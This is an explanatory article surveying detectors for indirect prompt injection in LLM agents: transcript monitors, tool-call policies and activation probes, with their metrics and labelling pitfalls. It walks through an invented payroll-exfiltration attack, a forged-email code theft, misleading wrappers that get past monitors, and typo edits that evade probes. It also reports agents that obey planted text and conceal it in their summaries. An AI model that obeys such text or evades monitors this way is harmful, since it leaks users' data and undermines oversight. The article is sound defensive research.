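# Combining detectors for attacks on LLM agents, and measuring overlap, lead time and uncertainty

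## Agent attacks, three kinds of detector, and how detection is scored

A hybrid attack detector monitors an agent built on a large language model (LLM) and combines two or more warning signals into a single alarm. These agents read email, browse the web, edit files and move money for their users. Much of the text they read therefore comes from strangers, some of whom plant instructions in it. Defenders commonly detect such attacks with a second language model that reads the agent's transcript, fixed rules on the actions the agent proposes, or a small classifier on the internal state of the agent's own model. Running several detectors at once costs money and tends to produce more false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if they catch different attacks. Detectors are usually scored one at a time, which does not show whether they do.

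### The agent loop and indirect prompt injection

An LLM takes in text and produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. A program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, and the model replies with a tool call, which gives the name of a function and its arguments. The program executes the call, appends the output to the text so far, and runs the model again on all of it. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. The whole process, from request to final reply, is called a run (many papers call it a "trajectory").

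He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, write the text that the model receives at step t as

H_t = (T, A_1, …, A_{t−1}, O_1, …, O_{t−1}),

where T is the user's task, the A's are the agent's earlier actions and the O's are the tool outputs. The model samples its next action from a probability distribution that depends on H_t, so the same request can lead to different runs. Anyone who controls one of the O's also has some influence over every action that comes after it. LLMs lack a formal way to tell instructions from data, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, point out, and an email body that reads like an order may work like one.

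In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker exploits this by placing instructions in content the agent will read, without touching the user's prompt. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the attack and demonstrated it on Bing Chat, among other systems. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) lists three later cases in deployed products, including a crafted email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot send internal data to an attacker without the user clicking anything.

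In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These percentages should not be applied to a live product, because the models are no longer the newest and the contestants could see the conversation before they wrote the attack, which real attackers mostly cannot. In most scenarios an attack also had to leave no clue in the agent's final reply, which is often the only part a user looks at, so users are poor detectors of these attacks.

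### One attack, step by step

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's unread mail. The second of three messages comes from an attacker posing as a supplier. Below the ordinary text, the attacker has added an instruction to send the payroll file to an outside address, supposedly for an audit, before continuing with the summary.

| Step | Call the agent proposes | What the tool returns | Point on the run |
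|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `list_unread()` | three subject lines | |
| 2 | `read_message(2)` | the message with the planted request | injected text arrives |
| 3 | `search_files("payroll")` | the location of the file | agent has adopted the goal |
| 4 | `send_email(outside address, payroll file)` | "sent" | harmful call proposed, then executed |
| 5 | `read_message(3)` | an ordinary message | |

The agent then writes a tidy summary of three emails and does not mention the file.

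The example is invented, but it resembles attacks that researchers have carried out. In one case from a red-teaming study (*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, 2026), a forged Gmail message claimed that the user had earlier asked the assistant to forward any Google verification codes, and the agent found a real code in the inbox and forwarded it. The planted text need not look like an attack. He et al. show a payload disguised as a company protocol for an "audit framework" that got past PromptArmor, an existing detector.

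The arrival of the text is easy to date because it coincides with a tool output. Adoption is harder to date because it happens inside the model, at some point between the output of step 2 and the call of step 3. Its first outward sign is a file search that would look normal in many runs without an attack. The harmful call is the first tool call or message that carries out the attacker's goal, here the email in step 4. The surrounding program can refuse this call after the model proposes it, but once the program executes it, the file has been sent.

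These points can lie far apart or nearly coincide. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, generated 12,536 synthetic runs and labelled each step as benign (B), injection point (I), hijacked (H) or failed injection (F). In their notation, the email run is B I H H B, a "partial hijack", in which the agent serves the attacker for a step or two and then returns to the user's task. In a "full hijack" it never returns, and in a "delayed execution" it continues the user's task for a while before taking the harmful step. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured the interval from the agent's first harmful commitment to the execution of the goal. The median in their injection runs was two messages, which leaves little time for a detector that responds only to bad behaviour.

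Under one standard attack wording, the six open models that Kale and Vishwanath tested carried out the attacker's task in only 9 to 30% of runs. In the other runs, the agent either never came across the planted text or read it but didn't carry out the task. Reading an injection is different from obeying one, and a detector for either can be bad at detecting the other.

### What each detector reads, and when it can first fire

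A transcript monitor is a language model instructed to read the text of a run and score how suspicious it is. In the email run, it could flag the attack as soon as step 2 returns, since the planted request is then in the transcript. Some designs run the monitor only after the agent has proposed its next action. One is *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), whose monitor receives the user's task, the proposed action, and the passages of outside text that seem to have driven that action. In one of the paper's examples, the planted text demands a money transfer, and the monitor flags the run when the agent has only proposed to look up a date, well before any money could move.

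A tool-call policy is a set of fixed rules that check a proposed call and allow it, block it or escalate it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) defines such a rule as a deterministic function of the tool's name, its arguments and the current state of the database, with no language model involved. *Agentao* (2026) adds a middle outcome, in which the system asks a person to confirm. The rules may be specific to a task. In *Sapien* (2026), an LLM writes them from the user's request before the agent begins work, and the policy engine then executes a call only if the rules allow it. Because a policy checks only tool calls, the arrival of an email doesn't trigger it. Unless it forbids the file search in step 3, it first fires in step 4, which is late in the attack but before the proposed call runs.

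A sensible rule for the email assistant would require every recipient to come from the user, which would stop the payroll file from being sent. An attacker could still have the agent send the right email to the right person with a phishing advertisement in the body, an example Wang et al. use against this kind of rule. More generally, He et al. distinguish attacks that need a tool the user's task does not need from attacks that only change the arguments of a tool the task needs. Restricting the list of tools does not stop the second kind.

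The activation probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of the agent's model. Activations, also called hidden states, are the long lists of numbers that each layer of an LLM produces as it processes text. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, take the activations after the model has processed the latest tool output and before it has generated the first word of its response. Their probe could therefore fire between steps 2 and 3. Running it requires access to the model's activations, which customers of a closed model normally do not get.

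An early signal of this kind mostly reflects the agent's exposure to an injection. Dong and colleagues label a moment positive when the latest tool output contains an injection, whatever the agent does next. They also had an LLM rewrite injections until the agent fell for them, and the probes still detected these almost perfectly. The activations therefore contained evidence of the attack even when the agent obeyed it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, find something similar by intervening on the activations. In controlled tests on Qwen models, a probe can distinguish instructions from data at earlier layers than those where changing the corresponding signal strongly changes the agent's choice of tool. A probe can thus correctly identify what the agent has read but give an operator little information about whether step 4 will follow.

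### Catch rate, false-alarm rate, threshold and AUROC

Monitors and probes produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold. If the score reaches the threshold at any step, the detector raises an alarm on the run. A policy that can only allow or block has no threshold to adjust, so its strictness is fixed. Testing either kind of detector on runs already known to contain an attack or not yields four counts. The counts here are made up.

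| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked runs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless runs | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is the share of attacked runs that raise at least one alarm, here 80/100 = 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that raise at least one alarm, here 30/1,000 = 3%. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never lower them, so a catch rate means very little without its false-alarm rate.

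Because attacks are rare outside test sets, a 3% false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If one run in a thousand is under attack, then in a million runs this detector catches 800 of the 1,000 attacks and flags 29,970 of the 999,000 harmless runs, which is about 37 false alarms for every real one. If the detector blocks the runs it flags, false alarms make users' tasks fail, as *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) stresses. If it only sends them to a slower second check, a false alarm just adds that check. The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per check or per run. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates that if a detector has a 5% false-alarm rate per check and runs ten independent checks per run, it flags 40% of harmless runs.

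Papers often avoid the choice of threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. With S⁺ for the score of a random attack and S⁻ for the score of a random harmless case,

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻).

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless run, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC can mislead because it doesn't measure performance at a particular threshold. If six of 100 harmless runs score above every attack and the other 94 score below every attack, the AUROC is 0.94. But any threshold that allows at most five false alarms is above every attack's score, so the detector catches none of them.

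Gao found a real example of this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, Slack and travel tasks that much of the research on injection detectors relies on. At a threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the injection at least once in ten attempts. The sample is small, and Gao acknowledges that it falls short of the minimum of 40 set beforehand. Even so, if the cases were independent, a detector with a true catch rate of 10% would miss all 38 less than 2% of the time.

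An AUROC also depends on which harmless runs the attacks are compared with. Pramod and colleagues had one model read the same injection runs under two sets of instructions. It scored 0.52 when told to judge the intent of the tasks in the conversation and 0.985 when told to judge the agent's current action. The harmless runs in that test also contained the injection, but the agent had refused it. A monitor that reacts to planted text would therefore react to both kinds of run and score poorly, though it might do well if the harmless runs contained only clean email.

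### What one number per detector leaves out

Suppose a monitor and a probe each catch 80 of 100 attacked runs and each raise a false alarm on 3% of harmless runs. If an alarm from either counts, the pair catches between 80 and 100 attacks, with a false-alarm rate between 3% and 6%. It catches 80 if both detectors miss the same 20 attacks, and all 100 if no attack escapes both. Finding where the pair falls in these ranges requires a record of which detector flagged each run, because even more precise separate scores would not settle it. If the pair's false-alarm rate is 6%, the fair comparison is with the better single detector, with its threshold lowered until it also reaches 6%.

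An average can also hide which attacks a detector misses. Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained a simple classifier on surface features of their runs, and it caught 55.4% of attacks overall. It caught 88.0% of the full hijacks but only 8.2% of the partial ones, the kind in the email example. Adding a detector that is mediocre overall but good at catching partial hijacks would help more than adding a second classifier with the same strengths.

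Adding a detector can make results worse. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a system in which an LLM judge reviewed every agent action that the rules had not blocked. The developers expected this to beat the rules alone in every respect. It did not, because the judge also flagged harmless actions when it lacked context such as the project's policy. Low agreement between detectors does not guarantee a gain either. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) studied monitors for backdoored code, a different problem from injection, and found almost no relation between how closely two monitors' scores agree and how much pairing them helps.

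The first thing to find out about a set of detectors is whether they miss different attacks at a false-alarm rate the operator can accept. The second is how long before the harmful call they warn. In the email run, alarms at step 2 and step 5 both count as catches, but only the one at step 2 saves the file. The third is how certain the first two answers are. Debenedetti and colleagues made AgentDojo's 629 attack cases by pairing each of 97 user tasks with each attacker goal in the same application, using 27 goals in all. A detector that misses one attacker goal may therefore miss it in dozens of runs, and those runs are then closer to one piece of evidence than to dozens.

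## How each detector turns a run into a score

A detector usually gives a result for each step of a run. Write s_t for the result at step t, counting a policy's "block" or "escalate" as 1 and its "allow" as 0. Raising an alarm when any step reaches the threshold amounts to scoring the whole run by the highest of these,

S = max(s_1, …, s_n).

One bad step is enough to lose a payroll file, and averaging the scores over forty steps would hide it. A detector can also score the run once after it finishes, using all the evidence, but by then it is too late to prevent the damage.

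### Transcript monitors

A monitor's developer first has to decide what text to give it. The fullest input contains the user's request, the agent's tool calls, everything the tools returned, and any reasoning the agent wrote before acting. Tool outputs are the hardest to decide on, because a monitor needs them to catch the email attack as early as step 2, but including them lets an attacker who plants text in a tool output influence the monitor as well as the agent.

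AlignmentCheck, another transcript monitor, avoids this by reading only the user's request and the agent's actions. In the email run, it has no evidence of the attack until the agent searches for the payroll file in step 3, and it must evaluate that search without seeing the email that asked for it. The attacker can get text to the monitor only if the agent copies it into its own calls.

Wang and colleagues tested how well their monitor, AgentWatcher, withstands text written to mislead it. They wrapped the planted instruction in messages such as a false definition of prompt injection that covers only database deletion. On a set of code-completion tasks, attacks with the false definition succeeded 22% of the time without the monitor and 9% with it. Roughly 40% of the attacks that would have worked therefore still got through, compared with less than 10% for attacks without such a wrapper.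 The monitor helped in every case they tried, but the tests used single documents, not agent runs.

Length is a separate problem, since one planted sentence is easy to overlook in a very long transcript. AgentWatcher therefore works in two stages, and the first cuts the text down. An LLM processes the request, the outside text and the agent's proposed action in a single pass. Inside the model, attention weights set how strongly each token (a word or piece of a word) draws on each earlier one. For every token i of the outside text, AgentWatcher averages the attention that the tokens j of the action pay to it, over all L layers and H attention heads:

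a_i = (1 / (L · H · |A|)) Σ_l Σ_h Σ_j Attn_{l,h}(i, j),

where |A| is the number of tokens in the action. It then slides a 10-token window along the text, finds the place with the highest average, and keeps that window with 150 tokens before it and 50 after. It repeats this until it has three passages that don't overlap, or 630 tokens in all. If the outside text is shorter than that, as three brief emails might be, the whole text goes through. The attention weights can come from a stand-in model (Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B), so the method also works when the agent's own model is closed.

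On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher did equally well against attacks whether its second stage received the three passages or the full text. On the longer code-completion documents, plain attacks succeeded 3% of the time with the three passages and 10% with the full text.

In the second stage, a small LLM receives the passages, a one-sentence summary of the user's request, the proposed action and a numbered list of rules. Ten rules describe what counts as an injection, such as a request for work beyond the user's task or text disguised as a system message. For agents with tools, further rules list exceptions. One exempts instructions from a source that the user named. For example, if the user asked the agent to read Alice's email and do what it says, Alice's instructions don't count as an injection. Without such a rule, the monitor would flag much ordinary work, but the rule also exempts instructions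 from an attacker who has taken over Alice's account.

The model writes a line or two of reasoning and then answers "No", or "Yes" followed by the offending text. The prompt requires a "Yes" even when the agent ignored the injection, so an alarm means only that a planted instruction is present. Detection depends heavily on how such prompts are worded. Pramod and colleagues found that the same model performed near chance with one set of instructions and nearly perfectly with another.

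A yes-or-no answer gives the operator no threshold to move, and the only way to make AgentWatcher stricter is to rewrite its rules. Other monitors ask for a number, say from 0 to 100. If the model keeps answering with the same few round numbers, the operator can only choose among those. A finer score is available where the developer can read the probabilities that the monitor's model assigns to its possible answers:

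s = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

This works best when the answer comes before any reasoning, because once the reasoning has reached a conclusion, the probability tends to be close to 0 or 1.

A monitor sometimes returns no score, because its model refuses to discuss the material or answers in a form that the program can't parse. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 600 pairs of model answers, and it refused six, all from one prompt about biosecurity. Even a 1% refusal rate matters, because such refusals cluster on the most dangerous material and an attacker might provoke them on purpose. Suppose a monitor catches 80 of 100 attacked runs and returns nothing on five. Its catch rate is 80% if a missing answer counts as no alarm, 85% if it counts as an alarm, and 84% if the evaluator drops the five runs. An operator could deploy only the first two rules,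 and the second must also apply to harmless runs, where it adds false alarms.

Monitors are slow. AgentWatcher took 8.2 seconds per check on one A100 graphics processor, so checking all five steps of the email run would add about 40 seconds to a task that should take a few seconds. Wang and colleagues suggest running the monitor only when the agent proposes a risky call. In the email run, it would check only the `send_email` call at step 4. The warning would come before the agent sends the file, but two steps after the text first made a warning possible.

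A conventional classifier trained on transcripts can score them with much less compute. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) turned the arguments and response of each tool call into sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. With only tool names, response lengths and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments, the classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.64 on tasks absent from training. With the embeddings they passed 0.89, and the best of them, built from decision trees, reached 0.975. This detector scores a session only after it ends. The exact figures are also open to doubt, because the harmless sessions came from eight different agent models while the attacks all targeted one, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise that model. The gap between 0.64 and 0.89 is still large enough to suggest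 that most of the evidence is in what the calls contain, and much less is in the list of tools the agent used.

In AgentWatcher's own tests on 200 AgentDojo cases, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the monitor cut attack success from 22% to 1%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 73% to 71%. These figures are not catch and false-alarm rates, because they also depend on what the agent would have done without the monitor. An attack that the agent would have ignored counts as a failed attack whether or not the monitor flagged it, and a false alarm doesn't lower the completion rate if the agent would have failed the task anyway.

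The errors that Wang and colleagues describe come from missing context. In one case, the user had asked for a pencil set, and the inbox held a message from Alice asking for a light bulb and giving her account name and password so that the agent could pay. The monitor flagged it. Alice was harmless in that test, but an attacker could have sent the same message word for word, so the text alone could not show whether the sender was harmless.

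### Tool-call policies

A policy uses much less text. Its input is the proposed call and whatever the surrounding program has recorded about the run, such as the user's request or the files the agent has opened.

How much it can stop depends on how much of the call it checks. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, built four policies of increasing strictness and tried them on the same 13 tasks. The first is an allowlist, which checks only whether the tool is permitted. The second also compares the arguments with permitted values. The third does the same after converting the arguments to a standard form, which defeats tricks such as a second recipient slipped into an address field or a file path that climbs out of the permitted folder. The fourth, the task-bound monitor, permits only the calls that the user's request authorises and stops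 confidential data from leaving. (Despite the name it is a policy and contains no language model.)

They first counted how many of 33 working attack variants each policy would let through. Then they put two real models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, behind the policies and ran 156 attacks on each combination of policy and model.

| Policy | Variants let through, of 33 | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B | Attacks that succeeded, 7B |
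|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66% | 86% |
| Allowlist | 27 | 42% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 9% | 22% |
| Task-bound monitor | 1 | 1.3% | 7.7% |

The models still proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of attacks with the task-bound monitor in place, so the low figures in the last row come from the policy. The simple and hardened checks look equally good with real models because the attacks were fixed texts that never disguised an argument. The count of variants shows how the checks would differ against a more inventive attacker. Both models are small and old by current standards, and 13% of the smaller one's attacked runs ended in undecodable output, which may hide further attacks.

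Argument checks compare values with a list, and data-source tracking, or taint tracking, adds a record of where the data came from. When a session takes in text from an outsider or opens something secret, the program marks the session (or, in finer versions, each value), and the mark restricts later calls. In the email run, the program marks the session at step 2 as containing a stranger's text. If the rules require a person to approve any outgoing email from a marked session, step 4 waits for that approval.

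For an email assistant, this coarse mark is on nearly all the time because most mail comes from outside, so the user would be approving messages all day. Tracking each value separately is more precise but restricts how the agent can work. Aljumaily and colleagues cite results for CaMeL, a system of this type, which completes 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it. Their own results on marked sessions come from a simulation with an assumed human reviewer, so they are weak evidence of how well marking sessions works in practice.

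Tracking also depends on correct labels. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) attacked OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, on a real machine with test accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. All 15 attacks through group chats succeeded on all five models they tried. OpenClaw passed messages from any group member to the model under the user's role, as though the owner had typed them. A policy that trusts everything labelled as the user's would trust these messages too.

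*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) sets traps for agents: three decoy tools that no honest task needs, one of them named `exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server`, and five fake credentials. It raises an alarm when an agent calls a decoy or makes a call that contains a fake credential. A conventional list of approved recipients, accounts and web addresses backs up the traps. Agents still called decoys 87 times when the planted text warned them that a decoy was a trap. Most detections, however, came from the list, which fired more than 100 times on each of four models, while the decoys fired 59 times on GPT-5-mini, 15 on GPT-4o-mini and never on Llama 3.3. The fake credentials caught nothing in the standard tests, because AgentDojo's agents don't browse the files where such credentials would be kept.

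LivePI's defence has two layers. The first checks incoming text for six families of suspicious phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, before the model reads it. The second decides how to handle each tool call, using rules that take any phrase match as one input, along with the call's arguments, its estimated cost and whether the session has touched anything secret. When several rules apply to the same call, the strictest verdict applies.

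With GPT-5.3-Codex as the agent, the two layers reduced attack success from 27.2% to 0% across 169 cases. An attack counted as stopped once a person had to approve it, which assumes that the person would refuse. Zhao and colleagues had also written seven rules for the benchmark's own scenarios, including ones for wallets, firewall settings and email, and they caution that the result is not a general claim of safety. It is better read as showing that rules can cover dangers somebody has listed in advance.

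On harmless work, the defence interrupted nine of 899 tool calls (1.0%), sending eight to review and blocking one. Only the share of runs that raised an alarm can be compared with a monitor's figure, and that share depends on how the interruptions were spread across the 123 tasks. It is 7.3% if they fell in nine different tasks and 0.8% if they all fell in one.

Policies take little time and compute to run. Rassul and Rashid measured less than 50 milliseconds per call for all their checks together, with no additional model calls. The main burden is the human work of writing the lists, keeping them current and handling reviews. An incomplete list blocks legitimate work. Rassul and Rashid's system raised no false alarms in 485 harmless runs, but those were 97 tasks run five times each on one model, GPT-4o-mini, with a list made for that environment.

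AgentShield's catch rate depends heavily on whether it is measured over all attack attempts or only those that succeeded. In a study of more than 6,800 runs, it raised an alarm on 25.8 to 36.5% of attempts, depending on the model. The agent ignored most of the other attempts, which left no suspicious call for a policy to catch. Among attacks that succeeded, Rassul and Rashid report that it caught 90.7% on GPT-4o-mini (117 of 129) and 100% on GPT-5-mini (125 of 125). These counts need some caution because, in 512 runs per model, they would mean that about a quarter of attacks succeeded, while the same paper elsewhere gives success rates without a defence of 10.0% and 0.0% for these two models.

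Some of AgentShield's misses were ordinary bugs. Llama 3.3 sometimes put spaces in a bank account number, which broke the exact comparison with the list, and DeepSeek-V3 put stolen credentials in a password field that AgentShield didn't check. Rassul and Rashid acknowledge a more serious limit, which is that AgentShield can't detect an attack that uses an approved tool, valid arguments and an approved recipient.

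The task-bound monitor's failures are examples of such attacks. On both Qwen models, they all occurred on one task, in which the agent writes a report on pressure readings and the attacker wants it to contain a false statement. The agent uses the right tool and the right file. On the larger model, 7.7% of the 156 attacks got through. That is 12 attacks, the number run on each task, so every attack on this task got through. A stricter check of the arguments wouldn't help unless the policy also included the true pressure.

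A policy also can't distinguish an attack from a model's mistake. Without any defence, the smaller Qwen model made unauthorised calls by mistake in 40% of harmless runs. The task-bound monitor blocked such calls, and the share of harmless tasks completed rose from 50% to 71%. Scoring the monitor as an attack detector would count those useful blocks as false alarms.

### Activation probes

The input to a probe is a vector h, the activations of one layer of the agent's model at one token. In Llama-3.1-8B, h has 4,096 numbers. Reading h requires the model's weights, or at least serving software that exposes the activations. Customers of a closed model could instead pass the same text through an open model and probe that, much as AgentWatcher borrows attention weights. The score would then reflect how the open model processes the email, which might differ from how the agent's model does.

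The standard probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds everything up:

s = w·h + b,

where w is a vector of 4,096 weights and b a constant. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it. The developer finds w and b by logistic regression on examples with known labels, y = 1 for an attack and y = 0 for a harmless text. A squashing function turns the score into a number between 0 and 1,

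p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)),

and training adjusts w and b to minimise

−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ],

usually with a penalty on large weights. An attack that gets a low p adds a lot to this sum, so the weights shift towards whatever separates the two classes in the training data. That may be a shortcut, such as the typical length or format of the attack examples.

The developer also has to choose the layer and the token. David and colleagues used the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B and trained on 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets. The most common choice of token is the last one before the model responds, because by then the model has processed everything that precedes it. The alternative is to pool over many tokens. Mean pooling averages the activations before scoring them,

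s = w·(h_1 + … + h_n)/n + b,

and maximum pooling scores every token and keeps the highest,

s = max(w·h_1 + b, …, w·h_n + b).

A planted instruction of 50 tokens in a 2,000-token email gets only 2.5% of the weight in a mean, so mean pooling can dilute it heavily. Maximum pooling preserves it, but a single odd token in a harmless email is then enough to cause a false alarm, and longer emails have more odd tokens. Attention pooling is a compromise between the two. It takes a weighted average and learns during training which tokens to weight most.

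The score is continuous, so thresholds are easy to adjust. The squashed version p resembles a probability, but it reflects the mix of attacks and harmless texts in the training data, where attacks are far more common than in real use. An agent's operator would compute the score after each tool output and use the maximum as the run's score, as with a monitor.

The linear probe takes far less compute to run than any other detector. The agent's model has to compute h anyway, and the probe adds about 4,000 multiplications to the billions the model performs. Most of the effort is in collecting labelled activations, which a developer has to do again for each new version of the model because the same direction represents something different in a different network.

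Probes can be fragile. David and colleagues made small, typo-like edits to messages, averaging 3.3 characters per message and mostly near the end. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a last-token probe's catch rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

A typo rotates h at that token by 43° to 56° on average but leaves its length about the same. If R is the length of h and θ the angle, the vector moves by 2R sin(θ/2), and the score can change by at most that distance times the length of w. Changing "France" to "Crance" in a question about its capital rotated the vector at the end of the message by 44°, which moved it by about three quarters of its own length, though the model still answered "Paris". The rotation fades quickly along the text, with less than 15% remaining ten tokens after the typo. A last-token probe is therefore at risk only if the typo falls close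 to the token it reads.

Pooling should therefore help, and it does when there are a few typos near the end. David and colleagues also tried a much harsher edit, with a typo in every second word. The table gives the loss in catch rate, in percentage points, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| What the probe reads | A few typos near the end | A typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
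| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Mean over the message, after a small neural network | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention pooling over the message | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Maximum pooling over the message | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Averaging over the whole message fails when every token is damaged, because no clean tokens remain to outweigh the damage. A more complex classifier at the last token lost 12.5 points, no better than the linear one, so where the probe reads matters more than how complex it is.

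Training on misspelled examples brought the last-token probe back to 93.8%. In a second remedy, which worked better, the program appends about 30 tokens of fixed text after the message, reads the probe at the end of that text, where the disturbance from the typos has faded, and discards the text before the model continues. A probe trained this way caught 98.7% of the attacks with typos. The extra text added under 4 milliseconds for a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds when the model handled 32 at once.

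The study tested these probes only on user messages, not on text planted in tool outputs. The weakness probably carries over to indirect injection, because the attacker controls the spelling of the planted text, but its effect would depend on where that text sits. An instruction in the middle of a long email has plenty of clean text after it, whereas an attacker who writes the whole email can put the typos in its last line.

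When David and colleagues held out whole datasets from training, the last-token probe caught only 38.9% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, on correctly spelled text. This loss of nearly 60 points is much larger than the 12 points lost to typos, and it is a better guide to how a probe will perform on attacks from a source that wasn't in its training data.

### What each detector cannot see

Better training or better rules would reduce many of the misses above, but others would remain because the detector never receives the information it needs to catch them.

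| Detector | What it cannot see by construction | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that reads tool outputs | Whether a sender is genuine; anything that a length limit or selection step removed | A real request from the supplier and a forged one with the same wording |
| Monitor that reads only the request and actions | The planted text; any attack that the agent has not yet acted on | The arrival of the instruction at step 2 |
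| Allowlist of tools | The arguments of a permitted call | The outside address, if the user's task also needs `send_email` |
| Argument checks | Whether permitted content is true or harmless | A false summary sent to the right person |
| Data-source tracking | Influence from text that carries the wrong label | A stranger's chat message recorded as the user's own |
| Decoy tools and credentials | Any attack that touches only real tools and data | The payroll file sent with the ordinary email tool |
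| Activation probe | Facts outside the model; tokens and layers it does not read | Who owns the outside address |

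## Choosing attacks, harmless runs and labels for the test

Each kind of detector misses different things, so the choice of test cases can determine which one looks best. An evaluator must first decide what counts as an attack, then which harmless cases to compare with it, what to keep out of the training data, and finally which attacks to run against which agent.

### Exposure, adoption and execution

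An attacked run can contain up to three events: exposure, when the agent reads the injected text; adoption, when it begins to pursue the attacker's goal; and execution, when the harmful call runs. The email assistant's run could end with any of these events.

| What happens in the run | Exposure | Adoption | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never opens the second message | no | no | no |
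| It reads the planted request and carries on with its summary | yes | no | no |
| It searches for the payroll file, finds nothing and carries on | yes | yes | no |
| It proposes the email and a policy blocks the call | yes | yes | no |
| It sends the file | yes | yes | yes |

If a benchmark labels runs by whether the attacker planted something, all five runs count as attacked, even the first, which contained nothing for the detectors to find.

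Even an exposure label depends on which tool outputs it covers. The label that Dong and colleagues use covers only the latest one, so the moment after step 2 of the email run is positive and the moment after the file search in step 3 is negative, even though the agent is by then working for the attacker. If a probe keeps firing at step 3, that counts as a false alarm.

To label execution, evaluators usually check the tool calls with a program. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if a target string appears in the arguments of a real tool call, not just in a reply. AgentDojo's official check requires the agent to achieve the attacker's goal in full. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a looser label, which requires a call that changes something and contains one of the attacker's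 identifiers, such as a bank account number. On the same banking runs, 48% of attacks succeeded by the looser label and 34% by the official one. The extra cases are partial successes, such as a transfer to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line. Such a transfer still harms the victim, so the looser label seems closer to what an operator wants to prevent.

AgentDojo also contains denial-of-service attacks, which its check counts as successful whenever the agent fails to complete the user's task. An agent that fails through incompetence therefore counts as hijacked. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) found 101 such runs among the 2,294 compromised runs they used.

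For adoption, Jia and colleagues offer a way to measure how closely it follows exposure. They replayed AgentDojo runs exactly up to the step at which the agent reads the injection, then had the agent finish each run four or eight times. Let p(s) be the chance that the agent complies from starting point s, and ȳ the overall share of runs in which it complies. Then

V = Var[p(s)] / (ȳ(1 − ȳ))

is the share of the variation in outcomes that is already fixed when the agent reads the text. It is 1 if every starting point leads always or never to compliance, and 0 if all of them have the same chance. For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 with the model's reasoning switched off and 0.62 with it on. For an agent that reasons before it acts, exposure is therefore a poorer guide to what happens next.

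Two runs of the same test case can also need different labels. In the same experiments, two runs agreed 90 to 99% of the time without reasoning and 65 to 94% with it. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning, getting a majority label that is right with 90% probability took 3 to 11 runs per case in three of AgentDojo's four applications. An evaluator who takes the label from one run and the detector's score from another adds this noise to the comparison.

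Mixing labels can also make two detectors look complementary when they aren't. In the invented counts below, an agent reads an injection in 100 runs and obeys it in 20. Both detectors miss the same two of those 20.

| | Agent obeys (20 runs) | Agent ignores it (80 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for exposure flags | 18 | 72 |
| Policy on tool calls flags | 18 | 0 |

With exposure as the label, the probe catches 90% of attacks and the policy catches 18%. The probe catches 72 attacks that the policy misses, and the two agree on only 28 of the 100 runs, so they seem to complement each other well. With execution as the label, each catches 18 of 20 attacks and they agree on all 20, so using both catches no more attacks than using one. The 72 extra alarms came from runs in which the policy had no harmful call to stop. The probe fires earlier, so it may still be worth having for its lead time.

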